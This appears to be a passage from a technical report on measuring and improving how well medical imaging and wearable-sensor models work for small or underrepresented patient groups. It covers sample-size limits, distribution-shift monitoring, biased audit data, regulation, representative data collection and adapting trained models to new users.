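Studies of people with amputations usually cannot get 200 cases per group. The prosthetic-hand experiments described earlier included 11 amputees. If a hand worked acceptably for nine of the 11, the 95 percent interval for the success rate would run from 52 to 95 percent. Recording more movements from each person helps only a little, because one person's recordings resemble each other. If 11 people each supply 100 movements and the correlation between one person's results is 0.3, the 1,100 movements are about as informative as 36 independent ones.

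A small study can still find a severe failure. If a prosthetic hand fails for 5 percent of able-bodied users, three failures among 11 amputees would be good evidence of a gap, since chance alone would produce three or more only about 1.5 percent of the time. But some groups are too small for even total failure to be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates such limits for differences in how often a model turns people down. If a model turns down half of all patients for a care programme and all four members of a small group, the result for that group is not significant, because chance would produce it one time in 16.

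An audit that finds no gap may therefore be weak evidence that none exists. Roy and colleagues list three possible explanations: there is no gap, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small. In their tests on simulated patients, a procedure for diagnosing the cause of a gap was right in all 144 cases when they gave it the correct features. When they gave it the wrong features, it missed all 48 gaps caused by the model and gave no warning.

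### Searching for groups that nobody has named

When the data do not record a group, such as disabled patients, an auditor can let an algorithm form the groups. A neural network converts each test image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. The algorithm then divides the embeddings into clusters. The auditor compares error rates between clusters and asks a clinician what the images in the clusters with the highest error rates have in common. The chest X-ray search described earlier worked this way. The algorithm could group patients with metal rods in their spines even if nobody had labelled them.

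However, the worst cluster will always look bad. If a model had a sensitivity of exactly 0.80 for everyone and an algorithm formed 50 clusters with 40 true cases each, the lowest measured sensitivity would typically be about 0.66 by chance. Auditors should therefore confirm a suspicious cluster on new images before treating it as a real gap.

Developers can also check the data for problems before they train a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported the tool's publication in July 2026. G-AUDIT looks for possible shortcuts by measuring two properties of each recorded attribute, both of which a dangerous shortcut needs: utility, which is how much the attribute reveals about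 the correct answer, and detectability, which is how well a network can infer the attribute from the image or record.

G-AUDIT checks a dataset for misleading associations that a model could use as shortcuts. In a collection of 25,331 skin images, the most likely shortcuts it found were the year of the image and its original height and width, probably because they reflect which camera or clinic produced it. Drenkow and colleagues estimate that a model that relied fully on such a shortcut could lose about 0.2 in AUC where the shortcut no longer worked. Skin colour had a utility of 0.000, so a model would gain nothing by using it to guess whether a lesion was malignant. This result does not show that the collection is safe for dark-skinned patients, because a model can also fail on dark skin if it was trained on too few images of it.

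### Monitoring without correct answers

After a model is released, a hospital may wait months to learn which patients were really ill. If it sees ten true cases a month from a group, it will take 20 months to collect 200 cases. Several kinds of monitor avoid this wait by comparing new data with a reference set from when the model was known to work.

A two-sample test measures the distance between the embeddings of the old and new images. It then shuffles the images between the two sets many times, recalculating the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than 95 percent of the distances from the shuffled sets, the monitor reports a shift.

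Another method is to train a classifier to tell old images from new ones, then test it on images it has not seen. If it is right only half the time, it cannot tell the two sets apart. If it does clearly better, the new images differ from the old ones in some way.

A monitor can also use the model's own predictions to estimate prevalence. If sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same, then

prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

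A model with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 flags 17 percent of patients when prevalence is 10 percent. If the share flagged rises to 24 percent, the formula gives a prevalence of 20 percent. But the share would also rise to 24 percent if prevalence stayed the same and the false-alarm rate rose to 0.18. In that case the model has become worse, and the formula would wrongly show an increase in disease.

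None of these methods reliably detects concept shift, a change in the link between inputs and outcomes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that tests for covariate shift assume this link is unchanged. For example, if dark skin changed the oxygen level that each oximeter light ratio corresponds to, but not how often each ratio occurs, only blood tests would reveal the error.

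| Method | What it detects best | What it can miss or misread |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test on embeddings | New scanners, different patients | Changes in prevalence; whether a shift does harm |
| Classifier that tells old from new | Subtle changes, given enough images | Whether a shift does harm |
| Comparison of the model's outputs | Changes in prevalence | Changes in patients or scanners that leave the outputs similar |
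| Prevalence estimate | How much more common a condition has become | Changes in the model's error rates, which look like changes in prevalence |

### How well monitors detect changes in patients

In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) tested three methods for detecting shifts on 130,486 retinal images from California. They trained a model to detect diabetic eye disease that needs referral, then simulated shifts by limiting the new images to one kind of patient or image.

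The model's sensitivity varied from 0.50 in Native American patients to 0.79 in Indian patients. The lowest figure is uncertain because it comes from only 261 images, but sensitivity was also low in White patients, at 0.54 across 2,977 images. The reported figures imply that the disease was much more common among the Indian patients, so using the same threshold for every group may explain part of the gap.

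The classifier trained to distinguish old images from new ones was the best monitor overall. With 500 images from each period for training and 500 for testing, it always detected a switch to patients with other eye diseases or to lower-quality images. A switch to only women was much harder to detect, and the classifier caught it 79 percent of the time even with 30,000 training images. Missing that shift would have done little harm, because the monitored model's sensitivity was 0.66 for both sexes.

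All three monitors detected a shift more easily when it was towards an ethnic group that was rare in the reference data. This is encouraging for detecting population shift, because groups missing from the training data are the most likely to trigger an alarm.

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) found that no single signal was enough to detect shifts in the data. On chest X-rays, a monitor that compared the model's outputs detected fewer than 5 percent of changes in the balance of women and men. Monitors that compared image features did much better on these changes but detected fewer than half of the changes in prevalence.

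Roschewitz and colleagues therefore combined the two and tried to identify the type of shift. Their method estimates the new prevalence from the model's outputs and resamples the reference images to match it. If the image features no longer differ, it attributes the shift to prevalence. If they still differ, the images have changed, and the method compares outputs again to check whether prevalence has changed too. With 1,000 new images, it correctly identified 95 percent of pure prevalence shifts and 85 percent of mixed ones. The researchers created these shifts by resampling existing collections, and the method has no category for concept shift.

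### Why an alarm is not proof of a gap

A large shift in the data can be harmless. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested a tumour-detection model on slides from two hospitals with unfamiliar scanners. Every monitor detected a large shift at both. The model's AUC fell by about 0.25 at one hospital but rose slightly at the other, even though the second hospital's images were, by one measure, twice as far from the reference set as the first hospital's.

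The model's confidence was a better guide. Its predicted probabilities bunched around 0.5 at the first hospital but stayed well apart at the second. However, two hospitals are a small sample, and checking confidence will not catch errors the model makes with high confidence. For example, a tracker that has learned to classify weak, slow steps as standing could do so with high confidence when someone shuffles.

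Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested a monitor on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The monitor compared the outputs of a model that predicts death within two weeks. It detected a shift when patients were younger, when they were admitted from nursing homes, and when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests. The model's AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease after the change in blood testing. The monitor found no shift between women and men, for whom the model performed about equally well, or after two hospitals upgraded a heart test.

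It also found a shift when a model moved from community to academic hospitals, but not in the other direction. It found no shift over the COVID-19 period as a whole, but a rolling 14-day window showed one in April 2020. A short window can reveal a brief change that a long average hides, but it also contains fewer people from any small group.

Moving a wearable can also set off an alarm. A watch moved to the other wrist records the same movement on different axes, which can look like a new kind of user. *REFIT* (Tang, 2026) checks for this by testing whether rotating or mirroring the axes makes the new data resemble the training data. It then estimates the model's accuracy on the new data without labels. If the model was right on 85 percent of labelled windows, the method finds the confidence level that 85 percent of those windows exceeded. If only 60 percent of a new user's windows exceed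 that level, it estimates an accuracy of 60 percent and can ask the user to put the sensor back in place. Tang tested the method on moved sensors but not on impaired users, whose movement may be unfamiliar even when the sensor is in the right place.

Hospitals that obtain the correct answers to check a model against can plot its error rate over time on a control chart, which raises an alarm when the rate leaves its normal range. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends these charts to separate real changes from ordinary variation. When Roy and colleagues used one to track gaps between groups, how often it raised false alarms or missed shifts depended more on which simulated patients it followed than on the disease. An alarm limit that suits one hospital may therefore not suit another.

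Someone also has to supply the labels and act on the alarms. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes software at six hospitals that records clinicians' feedback on each version of a model. This feedback could provide some of the labels. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, one participant described a model that did well on one group but said that "when I try it for different sub-groups, then it's not working".

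### Splitting a fall in accuracy into its parts

With some correctly labelled data from the target group, researchers can also investigate what kind of shift caused a fall in accuracy. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) does this by comparing the training and target groups on the inputs they share.

They first train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. They then give each source example more weight the more it looks like a target example, and do the reverse for target examples. The examples that could have come from either group count most. This produces two intermediate accuracies, shown here with invented figures for an activity tracker:

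| Data | Accuracy | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Source group | 90% | |
| Source group, weighted towards shared inputs | 85% | 5 points |
| Target group, weighted towards shared inputs | 81% | 4 points |
| Target group | 70% | 11 points |

The 5 points arise because inputs that were already difficult in the source group are more common in the target group. Giving those examples more weight in training may help. The 4 points come from concept shift, and fixing that takes labelled data from the target group or an extra input to the model. The 11 points come from inputs that are rare or absent in the source group, so developers should collect more of them.

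Cai and colleagues tested the method on US census data, where they knew the cause of each fall in accuracy. A model that predicted employment was 70 percent accurate in West Virginia, where they had trained it, and 61 percent accurate in Maryland. They had deliberately left education out of the model's inputs, and the method correctly attributed much of the fall to a change in the link between inputs and answers. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70 percent. In another test, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under. The method pointed to unfamiliar inputs, and training on all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66 to 73 percent.

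The method has two weaknesses for the groups in this report. It needs inputs that both groups share, and there may be few of them. When Campbell and colleagues sorted muscle signals by similarity, all ten amputees ended up apart from the able-bodied people. The method also doesn't separate the difficulty gap from the transfer gap, so it can't show whether the tracker's 11 points would disappear with a model trained on the target group.

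### When the audit data are themselves selected

A large, careful audit can still be wrong if the people in it are not typical of their group. Suppose a model detects 80 of 100 true cases in each of two groups, A and B. Doctors order a confirmatory scan for everyone the model flags. They also scan half of the cases it misses in group A, but only a tenth of those it misses in group B. The audit includes only people with a scan, so the measured sensitivity is 80/90, or 89 percent, in group A and 80/82, or 98 percent, in group B. The true sensitivity is 80 percent in both groups, but the model appears to work better for group B because doctors scanned fewer of the cases it missed there.

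An auditor who knows the scanning rates can restore both sensitivities to 80 percent by counting each missed case twice in group A and ten times in group B. If doctors chose patients for reasons that nobody recorded, the data alone cannot reveal the error. Pfohl and colleagues show that when selection depends only on inputs or group membership, the best possible model for each group remains valid in the wider population. If selection also depends on the outcome, even that model can be wrong in different ways for different groups.

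One proposal is for auditors to state how they think the data arose and add a weighted comparison to the usual one. The auditor weights the whole population to match one group on some characteristic, such as age, and compares the model's score on the weighted population with its score on the group. If sensitivity is 0.70 in the group, 0.80 overall and 0.71 overall after weighting by age, the group's age mix explains nearly all of the gap.

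A gap that can be explained this way can still be a fault in the model. If a model learned from too few older people, it will do badly on older people in every group, and the weighted comparison will show almost no problem. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a poorly fitted model from a task that is harder for some people.

### What manufacturers disclose

Walston and colleagues looked for subgroup results in 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Of these, 392 described the patients by sex, age, or race and ethnicity, but only 77 (14 percent of all 545) gave both the size of the groups and the product's performance in them. Eight did so for race or ethnicity. Recent studies were not significantly more likely to report subgroup results than older ones, and neither funding from the manufacturer nor personal ties to it made a clear difference.

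Official documents are no better in Japan. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that none of the documents for the approved products it reviewed there gave results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three did give results by scanner brand, so manufacturers can evidently break down their results when they choose to. One lung-nodule detector had a sensitivity of 65 percent on GE scanners and 69 percent on Canon scanners.

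The problem extends beyond general radiology. In *Data transparency is lacking for FDA-cleared Alzheimer's AI technology*, Carey reports similar concerns about devices for dementia. *Artificial-intelligence–based developmental screening for pre-school children (ages 3–6)* found only one screening tool with explicitly reported stable accuracy across sex, race and ethnicity.

### What regulators require

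Neither FDA clearance nor the European CE mark shows that a product works equally well for every group. Walston and colleagues point out that both indicate the product performs adequately for its intended use, and that manufacturers do not have to publish the evidence they submit.

In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that recommends testing on data representative of the intended patients and reporting results for relevant subgroups. Like the agency's oximeter guidance, it is not legally binding.

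A 2024 US anti-discrimination rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies to the users of a model rather than its maker. It covers hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding. From May 2025, it required them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The rule is unusual in naming disability, but it does not require anyone to measure accuracy by group. Anyone looking for tools that use race would also have missed the cost-based risk score that underestimated how ill Black patients were, because race was not one of its inputs. The rule's general ban on discrimination could still apply to such a score.

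The European Union's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor a product throughout its life and correct problems. Koch and colleagues suggest that shift detectors could be part of this work, with each alarm prompting an investigation rather than an automatic change to the model.

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring that training and test data for high-risk systems be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used, and be examined for bias. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe performance for specific groups. According to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, a category that has included medical devices.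 The Act sets no minimum number of people per group, so a manufacturer could report results for a group too small to reveal a serious gap.

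## How much does collecting more representative data help?

Adding data from a group that is nearly absent from a training set usually helps that group a lot. The benefit shrinks as the training set includes more people from the group, and data from an unsuitable source can make a model worse. A COVID-19 model trained on wearable data from a representative sample of 1,038 Americans stayed accurate on outside data, while one trained on 14,133 device owners did not. The two datasets may also have differed in ways other than who was in them.

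### How people drop out of a wearable data set

A person's recordings reach a training set only if that person has a device, agrees to take part, wears the device and shares enough data to be useful. Differences between groups multiply over these four steps. If each step retains 80 percent of one group's remaining members and 60 percent of another's, the training set will include 41 percent of the first group and 13 percent of the second.

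The All of Us Research Program, which the US National Institutes of Health runs, shows how much the first step matters. It aims to collect health data from at least a million people. At first it accepted Fitbit data only from participants who already used a Fitbit, but in 2021 it began giving devices to invited participants. Patten, Preble and colleagues (2026), in *The All of Us Research Program’s wearables dataset*, describe the resulting data from 59,018 people and compare those in each group who recorded enough activity:

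| | Brought their own Fitbit (32,035 people) | Received a Fitbit (22,474 people) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 77.3% | 55.1% |
| Black | 5.5% | 9.7% |
| Household income under $25,000 | 9.0% | 23.4% |
| Aged 75 or over | 2.9% | 10.3% |
| Serious difficulty walking or climbing stairs | 7.7% | 15.8% |
| Blind or serious difficulty seeing | 1.8% | 4.1% |
| Median daily steps | 6,867 | 5,797 |

The programme chose whom to invite, so these differences reflect the invitations as well as the free devices. Even with both groups combined, the participants are older, more often female and more highly educated than the US population.

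The data set includes 5,610 people who have serious difficulty walking, far more than any of the activity-detection studies described earlier. But developers can't use it to retrain an activity detector, because it contains step counts and summaries from Fitbit's software rather than raw acceleration data. Some of the 1,070-step difference between the two groups could be steps the software missed.

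Free devices also reached too few people to even out participation. *Demographic and Socioeconomic Factors Associated with Fitbit Ownership* (Carrier and Navalta, 2026) found Fitbit records for 10.3 percent of White participants and 4.1 percent of Black participants among 633,547 people in All of Us, counting the devices that the programme gave away. These figures are probably a little low, because about 6,000 people shared Fitbit data without the device information that the study used to identify owners.

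Studies next lose people when they ask for consent. In an English study of COVID-19, 2,524 of 4,031 participants agreed to join an additional study that used a phone app. According to *Engagement With mHealth COVID-19 Digital Biomarker Measurements in a Longitudinal Cohort Study*, those who joined were more likely to be male, employed and university-educated, and less likely to live in a deprived area or report a health condition.

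People who agree to take part may still not wear the device. *Characterization of Post-Viral Infection Behaviors Among Patients With Long COVID* reports that only 82 of 172 patients wore a Fitbit for at least 20 hours a day on at least seven days. Of those who didn't, 63 percent preferred Spanish, compared with 43 percent of those who did. The reasons for not wearing it included forgetfulness, rashes and difficulty with the technology. In All of Us, people who received a device were less likely to have a full year of data than those who brought their own, according to *11 million days of longitudinal Fitbit data reveal novel future health insights*.

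A model that predicts illness needs health information as well as sensor data. Only 44 percent of the All of Us participants with Fitbit data also supplied health records, physical measurements, genetic data and answers to the main surveys.

### When quality checks remove the sickest people

Researchers commonly discard days when someone wore the device for less than ten hours. *Population differences in wearable device wear time* (Hurwitz, Connelly and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to 11,901 All of Us participants who used their own Fitbits. The rule removed 74.4 percent of the days from people with major depression and 20.9 percent of the days from everyone else, so the share of days from people with depression fell from about 12 percent to 4 percent.

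The filter also changed the apparent difference in activity between people with and without depression. On the days it kept, people with depression took 999 fewer steps a day than other people. When Hurwitz and colleagues kept every day and adjusted for hours of wear, the difference was 796 steps. A model trained on the days that passed the filter would therefore learn from days that were unusual for people with depression.

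Most of the discarded data that Hurwitz and colleagues describe rescuing with the adjustment appear never to have been recorded. The ten-hour rule removed 181,668 days, but on 141,688 of them the Fitbit recorded no wear at all. A looser filter would recover the remaining 40,000 or so, about 6 percent of all days, which contained a usable signal. The rest could come only from people wearing the device more, which might mean a more comfortable strap, instructions in Spanish or a telephone call when the data stop.

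The size of the depression effect is also uncertain. The share of days on which people wore their Fitbits was 60 percentage points lower for those with a depression diagnosis than for those without, but the difference was 6 points for people who only reported depressive symptoms in a survey. More severe illness among diagnosed people could explain part of this gap, but a tenfold difference suggests that how the study counted days also matters.

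### A representative sample with supplied devices

*American Life in Realtime* (2023) describes a study, ALiR, that tries to prevent these losses from the start. The researchers recruited its 1,038 participants from a panel drawn at random from US postal addresses, so selection didn't depend on owning a watch. They supplied Fitbits, and tablets for answering surveys. The surveys cover influences on health that a wristband can't measure, such as food insecurity, housing and stress.

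In 2025, Ritika Chaturvedi and colleagues reported in *PNAS Nexus* that a COVID-19 detection model trained on these data had an AUC of 0.84 both within its own sample and on outside data. A model trained on data from 14,133 All of Us device owners had an AUC of 0.93 within its own sample but 0.68 outside it. Its performance fell most among older women and people who were not White.

If the All of Us device owners are the source group and the ALiR participants are the target group, the total gap of 0.25 splits into a difficulty gap of 0.09 and a transfer gap of 0.16. The true transfer gap could be larger, because the model trained on ALiR had data from less than a tenth as many people.

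The All of Us model's AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.68, which summaries of the result describe as a 35 percent drop. That figure probably comes from dividing by the lower score, using unrounded AUCs, since the drop of 0.25 is 37 percent of 0.68 but 27 percent of 0.93. Comparing the model with guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5, is more useful. The model's lead over guessing shrank from 0.43 to 0.18, a loss of 58 percent.

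How much of this loss comes from demographics is harder to say, because the two data sets could differ in several other ways:

- Labels: a clinic's record of an infection tends to capture people who were ill enough to seek care and had somewhere to go. A questionnaire also captures mild cases. A model trained on one kind of label will look worse when tested on the other, even if the people are the same.
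- Dates: vaccines and new variants changed how the illness affected the body, and people's activity changed too. All of Us participants walked less than usual in the spring of 2020 and normally take about 10 percent more or fewer steps depending on the season.
- Case mix: separating infected people from healthy ones is easier than separating COVID-19 from influenza, so an AUC depends on who the uninfected people are.
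- Devices: All of Us participants have used 41 Fitbit models, whereas a study that buys the devices can keep the hardware much more uniform.

The 0.93 may also be too high. *Machine learning COVID-19 detection from wearables*, from the health-data company Evidation, warns that when conditions are changing, all the training data must come from before the test data. Otherwise a model can learn which weeks had many infections and use the season to guess who was ill. If that happened here, the fall from 0.93 to 0.68 overstates the loss of real ability.

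The uneven losses support a demographic explanation, since we might expect a change of date or device to affect everyone. But a sample of 1,038 contains few infected older women of any one ethnicity, so the figures for individual groups must be imprecise.

Researchers could now run a cleaner test with All of Us data. They could train one model on people who brought their own Fitbits and another on an equal number who were given one, with data from the same months and labels from the same source, and then test both on people outside the training data who were given one. If the first model still did much worse, the cause would probably be differences in the people, their habits or their devices. Comparing only participants with the same Fitbit model would rule out differences in devices.

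### How to divide a sample between groups

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how many people to recruit from each group. *Representation Matters* (2021) treats this choice as part of training the model. It approximates the error in a group as the sum of three parts:

error in group g = c + a / (number from g)^p + b / (total number)^q

The first part, c, is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The second part shrinks as the group's own sample grows, and the third shrinks as data are added from any group, because people in different groups have some things in common. The developer estimates a, b, c, p and q separately for each group by training models on samples of different sizes and group mixtures.

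Suppose c is 5 percent, a and b are both 100, and p and q are both one half, so each denominator is a square root. Suppose also that the developer can recruit 10,000 people, and that 5 percent of the product's users belong to a minority group.

| Minority share of the sample | Error, majority | Error, minority | Average error over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.03% | 10.47% | 7.20% |
| 12% | 7.07% | 8.89% | 7.16% |
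| 20% | 7.12% | 8.24% | 7.17% |
| 50% | 7.41% | 7.41% | 7.41% |

Even a developer who cares only about the average error does better by including more minority participants than their 5 percent share of the population. The 700 extra minority participants in the second row reduce the minority's error by 1.6 points and raise the majority's by 0.04. Equal shares close the gap but raise the average error. A representative sample is therefore good for measuring a model's performance in the whole population, but a sample with extra people from small groups is often better for training one.

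The same formula shows which group to recruit next. If a study has 9,500 majority and 500 minority participants, adding 1,000 from the majority would lower the minority's error from 10.47 to 10.43 percent, while adding 1,000 from the minority would lower it to 8.5 percent.

Real groups differ in how much data from one helps a model on another, which changes a and b. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) proposes a way to predict this before collecting more data, by comparing the groups' embeddings in a trained network. If the embeddings overlap, examples from one group also teach the model about the other, and the proportion of each group matters little. If they form separate clusters, each group needs its own examples. In the paper's experiments, this rule matched results across several data sets and models, but the assumption that more data always helps a badly served group did not.

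The rule fits the evidence on prosthetic hands, where amputees' muscle signals form a separate cluster and adding amputees to an able-bodied training pool helped. But estimating how separate the groups are requires data from the small group, and the paper warns that a small sample can give the wrong answer. It also warns that companies could use such a result as an excuse not to invest in data from marginalised groups.

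### When more data makes a model worse

The formula above assumes that other people's data never does harm. Compton, Zhang and colleagues tested that assumption on chest X-rays in *When More is Less* (2023). They trained models on images from one hospital or from two, and measured accuracy in the worst-served group across both hospitals. In 43 percent of settings, the model trained on both hospitals did worse than a model trained on only one, even though its training data looked more like the test data.

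Their explanation is that the model learns a shortcut. Suppose 40 percent of the patients at hospital A have pneumonia and 5 percent at hospital B, and the two scanners leave slightly different marks on their images. A model trained only on hospital B can't use the mark to predict pneumonia, because every image has the same one. A model trained on both can learn to associate A's mark with pneumonia and B's with health. It will then miss more of the pneumonia cases at hospital B. Developers can remove this link by balancing the number of pneumonia cases from each hospital, but that often means discarding images, and Compton and colleagues found that balancing did not always help.

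Pooled wearable data could have the same fault. In the stroke study by O'Brien and colleagues, the healthy volunteers' recordings came from daily life and contained much more rest than the stroke survivors' recordings, which came mostly from a laboratory. A network trained on both might learn to associate signals that resemble home recordings with rest, and so miss some of a stroke survivor's walking at home.

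In *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024), Shen, Raji and Chen found a similar problem in intensive-care records. Adding patients from another hospital helps a model by giving it more examples, but hurts it by making the training data less like the patients it will be used on. Which effect is larger depends on how different the new hospital is and how much data the original hospital already had. They suggest measuring the difference between hospitals before combining their records. A clinic with 200 patients may gain from almost any outside data, while one with 20,000 has more reason to be selective.

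Both papers concern data added from a convenient source, so neither is an argument against collecting data from neglected groups. Developers run a risk when they fill a gap in the sample with whatever recordings of disabled or dark-skinned people are available, if those recordings also come from a different clinic, camera or protocol.

### Synthetic data for rare groups

Developers can also try to generate the missing examples with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into a realistic image in many small steps. They can specify the disease and the kind of patient the image should show. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024), Ktena, Wiles and colleagues used diffusion models to make extra tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin photographs, with more images for the rarer diseases and groups. Training classifiers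 on the real and synthetic images together made them more accurate and narrowed the gaps between groups, especially on images from hospitals or clinics that had supplied no labelled training data.

Ktena and colleagues measured these gains on real images. One likely reason for the gains is that a generator can recombine features of its training images. If those include many melanomas on light skin and many harmless moles on dark skin, it may produce a passable image of melanoma on dark skin. It can also learn from unlabelled images, which are much easier to obtain.

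An image generator has no medical knowledge beyond its training data. If its few examples don't show how inflammation looks on dark skin, it may darken the skin but keep the redness seen on light skin, and a classifier trained on those images will learn a sign that real patients with dark skin don't have. *Augmenting medical image classifiers with synthetic data from latent diffusion models* (Sagers et al., 2023) measured how far synthetic skin images could replace real ones. The benefit stopped growing at about ten synthetic images per real one, and it was much smaller than the benefit of adding real images.

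Synthetic images also cannot replace real ones in an audit. A test set from the same generator would contain the same errors as the synthetic training images, so a developer still needs images from real patients in the rare group to find out whether the method worked.

### Writing down who is in the data

A developer can correct for missing people only if the data set's documentation shows that they are missing. In December 2024, the international project STANDING Together published 29 recommendations for health data. Eighteen are for the people who create a data set. They should describe who is in it, who is likely to be missing and why, how they assigned categories such as ethnicity, and where labels could be less accurate for some groups. The other eleven are for people who use the data, who should choose data that suit the intended patients, compare performance between groups and report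 the limitations they find.

Documentation would settle some of the questions raised by the COVID-19 comparison, though it doesn't make a model more accurate. If readers knew the dates, the source of each label and the device models for both samples, they could quickly see which explanations were worth testing.

### What better data costs the people who supply it

Collecting more representative data places the heaviest burden on the smallest groups. If researchers recruit 500 people with a leg amputation and 500 without from one city, they need a large share of the city's leg amputees but almost none of its other residents. Several research teams may approach the same patients. Recording can also be tiring or painful, as it was for some of the amputees in NinaPro.

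People in small groups are also easier to identify, so the rules that protect their privacy can remove them from the results. All of Us hides any count below 20, so Patten and colleagues could not publish median steps for Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander participants. The programme also withholds area-level data for places with small populations, which forced Carrier and Navalta to exclude all 8,973 American Indian and Alaska Native participants from their analysis of income and Fitbit ownership. Synthetic data doesn't automatically protect privacy. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues recovered near-copies of individual training photographs from public image generators, and a person with a rare condition might be recognisable from such a copy.

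Some combinations of characteristics are so rare that any affordable sample would include few people who have them. If one person in ten uses a walking aid, one in ten has a tremor and one in ten is over 80, and the three are unrelated, then one person in a thousand has all three. A sample the size of American Life in Realtime would contain about one such person. Even people with similar impairments can need different data, as the people who changed to a new leg brace did.

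## Can a trained model be adapted to people it was not trained on?

Developers can often adapt a model to a new person or group using some labelled data from that person or group. In a test on three stroke survivors, adapting a model with about five minutes of recordings from each person raised the share of intended hand movements it followed correctly from 13 to 61 percent. Methods that use only unlabelled data can correct for a sensor that has moved. For new users, one of these methods raised macro-F1 by 7 to 10 points, but several others made models worse.

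### Retraining all or part of a network

Fine-tuning continues training an existing network on labelled data from the new group. Developers can update every layer, or they can freeze the early layers, which turn the signal into features, and update only the last ones, which turn the features into an answer. Freezing assumes that features learned from the original group also separate right answers from wrong ones in the new group. Updating every layer avoids that assumption, but the network may memorise a small data set instead of learning general patterns.

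Gundler, Wiederhold and Pötter-Nerger (2025) compared these options in people with Parkinson's disease in *Assessing the Generalizability of Foundation Models for the Recognition of Motor Examinations*. They started with a network pretrained on unlabelled wrist recordings from more than 100,000 people, whom they describe as healthy. They then trained it to recognise activities such as walking, sitting and rotating the hands, using data from 51 patients. On patients left out of training, F1 was 0.70 when they updated only the last layers, 0.69 when they updated all layers, and 0.55 when they trained the same network from scratch.

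All three scores were lower for 24 patients at a Hamburg hospital, at 0.48, 0.43 and 0.33 respectively. Adapting a model to a disease therefore did not guarantee good results in a new clinic. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because the hospital data contained no examples of standing, one of the five classes.

In *ReactEMG Stroke*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained a network on data from more than 650 able-bodied people, then adapted it to individual stroke survivors. The network reads forearm muscle signals to detect whether someone is trying to open the hand, close it or relax, so that a powered brace can help. The researchers tested it on recordings made with the arm raised, with the armband turned by 15 degrees, and late in the session, when participants were tired.

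| Training | Moments labelled correctly | Changes of intention followed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Able-bodied people only | 60% | 13% |
| The stroke survivor's own data only | 69% | 42% |
| Both, updating only the last layer | 75% | 53% |
| Both, adding a small adjustment to each layer | 78% | 61% |
| Both, updating every layer | 78% | 61% |

To follow a change correctly, the model had to detect it promptly and then make no errors until the next one. This measure is closer to what a brace wearer needs than the share of moments labelled correctly, which a model can keep fairly high by predicting "relax" most of the time.

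Updating only the last layer worked best for the person with the least hand impairment, while the other two needed changes throughout the network. Because there were only three participants, Wang and colleagues treat the link between impairment and the best method as a hypothesis. The benefit of pretraining may also look larger than it is, because they did not compare it with a simple classifier fitted to each person's own data. In earlier work on prosthetic hands, the apparent advantage of using other people's data disappeared when it was compared with a well-tuned classifier of that kind.

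### Calibrating to one person with very few labels

A model can be calibrated to a new user on the device itself. *Bridging Generalization and Personalization in Human Activity Recognition via On-Device Few-Shot Learning* (2025) describes a method that needs little memory because it updates only the model's last layer. The method improved average accuracy by 3.7, 17.4 and 3.7 percent on three data sets. The muscle-signal decoder in *Pre-training, personalization, and self-calibration* used only one second of recording per gesture for calibration.

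However, adapting a model with only a few labels can make it less accurate. In *SenseAgent*, Zhao, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a network on some of the users and sensor positions in four public activity data sets and tested it on others. Without adaptation, its average macro-F1 for new users was 0.77. Training a new last layer on eight randomly chosen labelled windows from each test case reduced this to 0.32. The data sets had 6 to 12 activities, so the eight windows often missed some of them, and the new layer had no examples of those to learn from.

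Choosing one labelled window per activity avoids that problem. The researchers tried a method that assigns each new window to the activity whose labelled example has the most similar features. It scored 0.64 for new users, below the unadapted network, because one window is a poor guide to how someone performs an activity. But when the sensor was in a new position and the original network did badly, the same method raised macro-F1 from 0.15 to 0.47 on one data set and from 0.45 to 0.69 on another. A developer therefore needs to know how well the original model works for a user before replacing any of it.

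### Correcting the predicted risks or the threshold

A model may rank people well but give risks that are too high or too low. If only prevalence has changed, developers can correct the odds of disease (the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it):

corrected odds = predicted odds × (odds of disease in the target group) / (odds of disease in the source group)

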